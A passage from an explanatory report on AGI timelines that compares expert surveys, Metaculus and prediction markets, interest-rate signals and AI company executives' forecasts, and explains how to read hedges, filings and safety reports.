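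Asking experts about past progress may have an even larger effect. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and nearly all of them said less than 10% of the way. At 10% every 20 years, getting all the way to human-level ability would take 200 years. Hanson's sample was tiny, and AI Impacts reports that answers to similar questions in its 2016 survey did not, at first look, imply such long timelines.

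### Criticisms of the surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its survey and 15% took part, down from 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. If researchers with short timelines are more likely to answer, the median forecast will be too early.

Grace responds to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. Her team wrote to every author it could contact, offered payment and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because a question annoyed them.

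These steps make a severe bias less likely but can't rule one out. The most convincing check in the FAQ is about the survey's risk estimates. When Grace's team kept only respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe remained at 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the survey's result on risk, but weaker evidence on whether the dates are biased.

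For dates, however, the available evidence suggests that non-response made the published median slightly too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. As a rough illustration, if half of all invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and correcting for the missing 8 percentage points would move the median about a year earlier, which is a small change compared with the effects of question wording.

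A bias that stays the same from one round to the next also distorts comparisons between rounds less. If respondents are always five years more optimistic than nonrespondents, every median is five years too early, but the change between medians is correct. The surveys are therefore more reliable for the drop between 2022 and 2023 than for the 2047 date itself.

Framing is a more serious problem. Grace, of AI Impacts, lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's limitations. To address it, she asks questions in several forms, reports how much the answers differ, and keeps the same forms in every round. The team gives the two HLMI forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. This consistency helps keep the rounds comparable, but the average of 17 and 34 years is accurate only if the truth lies about halfway between them.

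Critics also say that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the nontechnical factors that affect AI progress. According to the FAQ, individual answers vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole could still be accurate. Its defense of the survey is that policymakers have to guess about the future whatever they do. Even deciding not to regulate a technology this year relies on a guess about how soon it will matter, and the estimates of thousands of informed people may be better than one official's unstated guess.

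That is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to rely on the exact year. Grace herself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis.

### What has appeared since the 2023 survey

The 2047 figure dates from October 2023, so it was more than three years old by the end of 2026. Before using it as the current expert view, an analyst should look up the HLMI median from AI Impacts' 2024 round, which used nearly the same questions and is the best available continuation of the series.

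Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI agents to go from assisting with AI development to carrying it out on their own, but they disagreed about when. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to produce a useful median date, but this difference suggests that a survey's median could depend on its mix of academic and company researchers.

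Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Neither group represents AI researchers in general. Still, a survey that recruits mainly from the leading companies could easily report much shorter timelines than one that recruits researchers through their conference papers, and a newspaper might call both groups "AI experts".

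In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference can't be converted into a median arrival date for AGI, since a researcher might want a slowdown because AGI seems close or because the risks would be unacceptable whenever it came.

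Newer expert medians are not always earlier. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives a median of 2050 for AGI from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. That panel's definition covers only nonphysical work, and its members are not a sample of conference authors, so its median is not a revision of the 2047 figure.

### Reading "later than the expert median"

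If a forecaster said in December 2026 that there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, someone could fairly compare that forecast with any of the expert medians listed below.

| Reference point | Median | How 2060 compares |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 survey | 2060 | Same year |
| HLMI, 2023 survey, both forms combined | 2047 | 13 years later |
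| HLMI, 2023 survey, fixed probabilities | 2040 | 20 years later |
| HLMI, 2023 survey, fixed years | 2057 | 3 years later |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 survey | 2116 | 56 years earlier |

The combined HLMI median is the natural benchmark because the forecast uses the HLMI definition. By that standard, the forecast is conservative in the sense that its date is late, but it is not extreme. The 2023 aggregate gives a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive after 2047 and a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2186, and a forecast of 2060 is well inside that range. The comparison also doesn't show that most researchers would disagree with the forecaster, because the aggregate is an average of probabilities rather than a count of votes.

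The forecaster had seen three years of AI progress that the 2023 respondents had not. The forecast date is 13 years later than the 2023 median, but its distance from current opinion would be larger if researchers now expect HLMI sooner, and smaller if they now expect it later.

When two forecasts define their milestones differently, knowing which milestone is easier is more informative than knowing how many years separate the dates. If the 2060 forecast were for top-expert-dominating AI, an easier milestone than HLMI, a date 13 years later than the HLMI median would be more conservative than it looks. If 2060 were instead the forecaster's date for most jobs disappearing, the forecaster might agree exactly with the expert median, expecting HLMI in 2047 and another 13 years for employers to adopt it.

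## Comparing it with forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Surveys of AI researchers go out of date between rounds, but the numbers on forecasting platforms and prediction markets can change daily. People therefore often judge whether an AI forecast is early or late by comparing it with those numbers. Platforms and markets produce their numbers differently, and the difference matters most for distant events.

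On a platform such as Metaculus, each user answers a question about a date by entering a probability distribution, and the site combines these into a running community median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus scores users for accuracy once the answer is known, so someone who forecasts AGI for 2033 may wait years for a score.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies a roughly 30% chance of the event. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Nobody buys or sells anything on Metaculus, though many people call it a prediction market, including Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

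### How the Metaculus medians have moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI. One asks when a "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known, and the other asks when someone will announce the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests.

| Vintage | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2050 early in the year, 2032 by August | About 2070 | OpenAI released GPT-3 |
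| October 2021 | 2047 | | No obvious trigger |
| Spring 2022 | 2042, then 2036 in April | Mid-2057 | DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | | ChatGPT had been out for nine days |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | OpenAI released GPT-4 |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | First reasoning models |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | Disappointment with reasoning models |

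The largest fall came in the year to spring 2023. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weakly general median fell by almost 17 years and the general-AI median by almost 26. ChatGPT, released in the middle of that year, can't explain most of the change in the weakly general question. According to the blog New Savanna (2022), Scott Alexander attributed the April drop to the announcement of an image generator (DALL-E 2), a large language model (PaLM) and a study of how to scale such models (Chinchilla). By December 9 the median had already reached October 2027, and New Savanna doubted that ChatGPT had moved it much.

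The medians have also moved later. The median date for weakly general AI slipped by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021. The general-AI median drifted later through 2021, then reversed sharply. In the comments on Chris_Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, gwern could not recall anything around December 2021 that would explain the reversal. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month.

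During 2025 the median forecast for general AI moved more than two years later. Wiblin attributes this mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies had trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and the gains did not carry over to chores such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models longer to think, which is expensive to keep extending. Wiblin is unsure of this explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, both two years later than the forecast a year earlier.

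The February Metaculus median of 2033 may not reflect opinion at the end of 2026, so the live median is a better reference point in December. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two dated estimates. Everyone in that group who revised their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Extending the medians' own trend is also risky. In March 2023 Gabe M, a commenter on Chris_Leong's post, fitted a straight line to the general-AI forecasts and found that the predicted date was getting 5.5 years earlier each year. The line implied that AGI would arrive on October 9, 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since the start of 2022 gave October 31, 2023.

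### What the resolution criteria require

Each Metaculus question describes four tests that a single system must pass. The system must also be able to explain what it is doing.

| Question | Test | What could distort the date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass for human in a typed conversation | Somebody has to stage the contest |
| Weakly general | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Narrow language skill is enough |
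| Weakly general | Do the math section of the SAT from images, without special training | Developers may not disclose their training data |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Few developers have a reason to try |
| General | Pass for human during two hours of hostile questioning that includes images | The result depends on the judges |
| General | Assemble a model car from instructions | Robotics lags behind other AI |
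| General | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | Developers move on to newer tests |
| General | Solve at least 90% of problems on APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt | Developers move on to newer tests |

Both questions also depend on public knowledge. If a company built a qualifying system and kept it secret for a year, the Metaculus date would be a year after the system was built.

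80,000 Hours considers the general-AI definition both too strict and too loose. An AI able to do any remote job could still fail the robotics test. But the definition doesn't require working independently on a long project or having a new scientific idea, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote work. A Manifold user opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on whether the system that settles the question will be too weak to deserve the name AGI. The market stood at 76%, although hardly anyone had traded in it.

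A median can move because users change their minds about one clause of a question, even if their view of AI's general abilities stays the same. One forecaster on the weakly general question had doubted anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single model that did both, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. Much of that eight-year revision was about what researchers would choose to build. Someone using the question to judge when AI could replace office workers had less reason to revise their estimate.

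Forecasts on related questions can also conflict. In March 2023 the two AGI medians were about eight years apart, yet the forecast on a third Metaculus question was 42.6 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Christopher King, another commenter on Chris_Leong's post, pointed out that the wait for superintelligence should be at least as long as the wait for general AI. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. The difference between two medians also need not equal the median of the differences, and different people may have answered each question. But the conflict is large enough that subtracting one Metaculus date from another isn't a reliable way to estimate how fast AI will advance between them.

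### When the crowd changes

About 60 people joined the weakly general question within a few days in April 2022, increasing the number of forecasters by roughly a fifth. Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, about √n new forecasters can substantially shift the median of a question that has n, or about 17 for a question with 298. About 60 newcomers with short timelines could therefore have produced that month's six-year drop even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. We can't tell from the median alone how much of the drop came from forecasters revising their predictions and how much came from new people joining.

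The crowd's makeup can matter even when the definition is fixed. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that used the Metaculus general-AI definition:

| Group | Vintage | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Late 2040s |
| Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who follow AI closely | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 |

Some of the spread reflects news that arrived between the forecasts, above all ChatGPT. The groups also differ in their interest in AI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that people unusually interested in AI dominate the Metaculus forecast. That doesn't necessarily make the forecast worse, since Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

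### Why market prices are poor guides to distant events

In early 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 14% chance of AGI that year, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029, so the median fell in 2028. The Metaculus median for general AI was two or three years later. Part of the gap probably came from the definitions, since Manifold defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can and did not require a robot.

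Kalshi and Polymarket contracts put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 at 24% and 27%, higher than Manifold's 14% for AGI arriving at all, from any developer. Traders could consistently hold both views if they thought OpenAI might announce AGI without having built it. Although these prices were nearly two years old by December 2026, they still show why a market on an announcement is a bad reference point for a forecast about capability.

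One further problem with long-dated contracts is that they lock up money. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and a trader who thinks the chance is 50% could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the trading account pays no interest, the contract is worth 0.50 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ to this trader, or about 34 cents. A bet against AGI is worth the same. The trader will buy "Yes" below 34 cents and "No" when the "Yes" price is above 66 cents, but will do nothing at prices in between. Even if every trader thought the chance was 50%, the market could show 40% or 60% for years.

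Thin trading widens the range, as Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows on a contract much nearer to settlement. In November 2026 the site displayed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying "Yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "No" cost 96.8 cents, so the pair cost $1.08 and could pay only $1. Someone who believed the true chance was 4% or 10% could not profit by correcting the displayed figure. People had traded about $52,000 on that outcome, and they have less reason to keep prices accurate on a question about AGI in the 2030s.

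The payoff may also be worth little if the event happens. AGI could make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters, or it could kill everyone. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance but expects a dollar to be worth only a tenth as much afterward. A dollar kept in cash has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55, and a "Yes" contract has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The trader should therefore pay no more than 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 cents, for the contract, even though they think AGI has a 50% chance.

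The same calculation can also give a higher price. A trader who expects to lose their job to AI might value a dollar twice as much afterward, and would pay up to 67 cents for the same contract as insurance. To recover a probability from the price, an analyst would need to know what traders think money will be worth after AGI.

### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than prediction markets, so they avoid the problem of thin trading. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that these markets were not expecting transformative AI soon, and developed the argument in a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

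r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ measures how much people discount the future, including because they might die, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them, so lenders would demand higher interest in both cases.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or bonds were badly mispriced, in which case investors could make a lot of money.

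The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. If growth like that is only possible, the effect is smaller, because a bond keeps its usual value in the futures where transformative AI doesn't arrive. If those futures have a 50% chance, the bond's price can fall by at most half. That would raise the annual rate by at most 2.3 percentage points on a 30-year bond (ln 2 ÷ 30) and 6.9 points on a ten-year bond.

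Within this model, low rates in 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect a transformation within ten years. They were much weaker evidence about whether investors expected one within 30 years. The observed rate of 1.6% was already 1.4 points below the 3% that the model predicts for ordinary growth, and an error that large could hide the effect on rates of a one-in-three chance of transformative AI.

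Critics also dispute the link between AI and saving. One reply, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that there is more than one kind of economic growth, so faster growth need not raise rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which investors differ from one another and rates fall instead. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate drops to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

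Another objection is that investors who expect AGI soon may be unable to correct interest rates that are too low. They might profit from betting on higher rates, but only if rates rise before AGI makes the profit irrelevant, and that might require tens of millions of ordinary savers to start spending more. Chow and colleagues reply to a related worry, that only a few people will get rich, by noting that asset prices depend most on the wealthy. But even very rich people can spend only so much more on themselves. The objection applies less to stocks, since investors who foresaw demand for AI chips made money long before any AGI.

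Later data make the signal harder to read. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined bond yields around 30 major model releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that crowd forecasters treated as good news about AI progress. Under the Ramsey rule, such news should have raised yields.

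*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions the reading that investors were lowering their expectations of growth. In Maresca's model, yields can fall even if investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi's result is decent evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but nobody can turn a yield into a median arrival date until economists agree on which direction yields should move.

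### Choosing between a platform and a survey

Suppose that in February 2026 someone forecast a median of 2040 for the Metaculus version of general AI. The platform median was 2033, so the forecast was seven years later and therefore conservative in the late-date sense. Compared with the 2047 HLMI median from the 2023 expert survey, it would have looked seven years early. The platform was the better reference point in this case because its forecast used the same definition and was made at the same time. The survey was more than two years old and covered a harder milestone.

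The survey is better for finding out what AI researchers believe. Its organizers chose whom to invite and recorded who answered, while Metaculus users decide for themselves whether to take part and can see and copy the community forecast. Changes between the survey's rounds are also easier to interpret. Metaculus's weakly general AI question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by spring 2023, so its first and latest medians come from very different groups. Despite its inconsistencies, the survey's question on full automation of labor is more relevant to a forecast about jobs than a test that includes building a model car.

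## Comparing it with what AI companies have said

Company leaders usually predict earlier dates than the surveys or the platforms. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A forecast of 2035 is conservative by that standard, although it is 12 years earlier than the HLMI median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

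AI company executives know things outside forecasters don't, since they see models before release and decide how fast to build the next ones. They also benefit when investors, recruits and governments believe them. Before comparing a forecast with an executive's date, an analyst should check which event the date refers to and how firmly the executive committed to that date.

### The dated statements

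The table groups the main statements by company. Besides Amodei and Anthropic, it covers Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

| Vintage | Speaker | Event | When | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence | This decade | "Could" |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | A few thousand days | Possible, but may take longer |
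| October 2025 | Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | An internal goal |
| February 2026 | Altman | Early versions of superintelligence | A couple of years | "May" |
| August 2023 | Amodei | AI that resembles a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years | "Could" |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "Most likely" |
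| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" | As little as one or two years | Could take considerably longer |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade | "Could" |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Three to five years | "Probably" |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Five to ten years | A loose range |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | By the end of the decade | 50% chance |

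Altman's date for superintelligence moved earlier. Counting from September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 days in December 2032, while the February 2026 statement points to about 2028. Some of the shift may come from the later statement's phrase "early versions", which sets a lower standard. Between the two statements, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" but gave dates only for smaller steps. He thought systems that reach novel insights would likely arrive in 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

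Hassabis's forecast has changed less. His two answers from early 2025 give different ranges, 2028 to 2030 and 2030 to 2035, but both include 2030, as does his statement from January 2026. The January 2026 statement is the most useful of the three because it gives a probability.

Amodei's earliest date moved from 2025 to 2027 between the first and last statements in the table, but the wait he expected got shorter and his standard rose. In 2023 he described a model that could pass for an educated person in conversation. His later standard, "powerful AI", is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can also work on its own for days or weeks.

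The March 2025 statement comes from Anthropic's recommendations to the White House, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. When Anthropic announced them, it cited Amodei's October 2024 essay as the source of its date. But Amodei had written in the essay only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which is the early end of a range. Anthropic told the government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's January 2025 post supports that wording much better than the essay. An official who read only the submission would not have learned that Amodei had also thought powerful AI might take much longer.

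At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's window was open and had a few months left to run.

### How OpenAI met its first research goal

In October 2025 OpenAI shifted the milestone it wanted people to watch from AGI to an automated AI researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman planned to build one by March 2028 and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". He also aimed for an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

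The change was defensible, because people use "AGI" to mean several things. The term also mattered contractually for OpenAI, because an agreement it announced with Microsoft the same day required an independent panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a reporter called these dates a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman had presented them as internal goals that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach. A company can sensibly set a target it has a one-in-three chance of hitting, so March 2028 is not necessarily anyone's median forecast.

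OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, dated September 6, 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October announcement had described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, but this definition mentions no hardware. TechRadar was guessing in 2025 when it told readers to think of the intern as ChatGPT with added functionality. OpenAI met its deadline, but an outsider would have struggled to say beforehand what would count as missing it.

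OpenAI published usage figures with the announcement. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of human work, and that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show that researchers rely heavily on AI agents, but not that research is going three times as fast. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind the usage figures.

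OpenAI kept March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, which it describes as working under human supervision. The superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's forecast is a harder milestone, because it has to outdo a company's best researchers without human help. OpenAI could meet its goal on time while that milestone was still years away, so a forecaster who expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2030 doesn't necessarily disagree with OpenAI.

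### The date Shane Legg kept

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Since before then, he has predicted human-level AI around 2028, a date that once seemed extreme and now seems moderate.

Legg's forecasts are well documented from 2009 on. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that he had held the view for about a decade, a claim that depends on his memory. In 2011, answering Kruel's poll, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He gave a 50% chance by 2028 again in a podcast interview in October 2023, and in December 2025 he repeated it for what he called "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

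| Vintage | Reference point | Its date | Legg's 2028 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 attendees, Turing test | 2040 | 12 years earlier |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2040–2050 | 12 to 22 years earlier |
| 2016 | AI researchers, HLMI | 2061 | 33 years earlier |
| 2023 | AI researchers, HLMI | 2047 | 19 years earlier |
| February 2026 | Metaculus, first general AI system | 2033 | 5 years earlier |
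| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | About the same |

HLMI is a much harder milestone than minimal AGI, so the 33-year gap in 2016 exaggerates how unusual Legg's forecast was. In the last row, the dates alone hide that Legg is now slightly conservative by comparison, because the AI Futures Project gives roughly his date for a harder milestone than his.

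A forecaster who keeps the same date for years is also revising the forecast. At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a lognormal distribution with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Those two numbers determine the whole curve, which has a median of about 2027 and gives a 43% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. When that didn't happen, someone who had learned nothing else since 2011 would have had to rule out those early dates and scale up the remaining probabilities, moving the median to the middle of 2030. Legg still said 2028, so he must have seen enough progress to bring his estimate forward by more than two years.

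The middle of Legg's forecast stayed steady for a long time, but the rest of his distribution was less steady. The 2011 curve reaches 90% in about 2036, but only months earlier he had given Kruel 2050 for the same probability. A planner who cares about the chance of a long delay therefore can't learn much from the steady middle.

### Whether incentives explain the dates

Critics often dismiss company timelines as marketing, and the companies do have strong reasons to name early dates. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. These commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, and investors are more likely to believe it will if they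 expect powerful AI soon.

Early dates also help companies hire, since ambitious researchers want to be where the decisive work happens. They help companies gain influence too. In the submission that gave its 2026–27 date, Anthropic also asked the government for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away rather than twenty.

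Other incentives favor restraint. An executive who predicts that the company's product will soon be dangerous gives regulators a reason to act, and may give a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew of the danger. Selling shares to the public adds legal risk. In the United States, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration document, and the issuer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but it excludes forecasts made for an initial public offering.

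Because the rule covers omissions too, a company's lawyers will want it to promise little about its future and disclose a good deal about its risks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, argues that Anthropic played down the danger of advanced AI and mentioned existential risk only briefly. According to him, the company also described AI that improves its own successors as central to its business plan, and expected to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic made cautious claims about harm and quite bold ones about capability, so calling the document "cautious" is too vague.

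If needing money led companies to forecast early dates, those that depend on outside investors should give earlier dates than those that don't. Amodei and Hassabis fit this pattern, since Hassabis's parent company can pay for research out of its advertising profits. But they are only two people, and Legg, who works for the same parent company as Hassabis, chose 2028 before he had a company to finance. The AI Futures Project has no AI product to sell, yet its dates are as early as Anthropic's.

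In 2026, executives said more as their systems became more capable and governments paid more attention. If fear of regulation were the stronger force, they should have said less. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that labs agree on limits to superintelligence. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

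A warning like that can also serve a company's interests. It advertises how powerful the product is, and it can build support for rules that bind every lab, which protect a cautious lab from falling behind. A statement is better evidence when acting on it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons. A company that thought advanced AI was decades away would have little reason to accept such delays.

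Selection probably explains more of the early dates than salesmanship does. People who already expected AGI soon were the most likely to found or join these companies, as Legg's history suggests. The 91% of Anthropic staff who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may have been sincere. They could still be wrong, and forecasts from colleagues who joined for the same reason are not independent evidence. An analyst has no good basis for correcting a company's date by adding a fixed number of years. It is safer to give more weight to insiders' reports about their current systems than to their guesses about the next decade.

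### Reading a cautious sentence

How much a hedge tells the reader depends on where it appears.

In an interview, people answer quickly and the interviewer often chooses the milestone. Hassabis's ranges from early 2025 are typical, and a journalist could have made his timeline sound twice as long by quoting one range instead of the other. It helps to look for a probability and for the same speaker's answer on another occasion. Large claims with no date, such as Altman's "close", can't serve as a reference point. When an executive makes a narrow prediction with a deadline, readers can at least check it later, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does.

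Unlike forecasts, safety reports assess whether a particular model is dangerous now. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers and that the risk of the model automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces this conclusion mainly to a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. If two of them changed their minds, the result would move by more than 12 percentage points. Even if the staff were right, "very low" described the risk from one model in one month and was not a forecast that automated research was far off.

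An analyst reading a securities filing should first check what type of document it is. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) used a Rule 135 notice to announce its plan to go public. The rule limits such notices to a few facts about the offering, so the absence of an AI forecast is no evidence of doubt. The full registration document can contain much more, but companies revise it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

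Anthropic amended it, and the November 10 version contains a sentence that is easy to misread. Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

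It would be wrong to report that Anthropic's AI had passed the threshold in practice, or to conclude that nothing had sped up. The sentence gives the grounds for a decision and doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. Only days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The sentence is still an unusually serious forecast, because the company made it where a misstatement could bring a lawsuit. But it has no date, so readers can't tell whether another forecast is earlier or later.

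Company research posts can be even harder to interpret, because the forecast may depend on a technical measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. "Conceivably" does not specify a probability, and "as soon as" refers to the early end of a range. The forecast is also about a burst of research progress, which might or might not lead to AGI.

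The scores suggest a more definite forecast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

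That calculation assumes that the new rate will last, but the rate itself may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation, but adds that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's models improved in that period mostly through later stages of training and through learning to reason at length. Capability can therefore rise a great deal while log-perplexity stays flat. Pachocki's 2027 doesn't belong in a table of median arrival dates until someone shows which abilities appear at which score.

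## Tracing what skeptics have claimed

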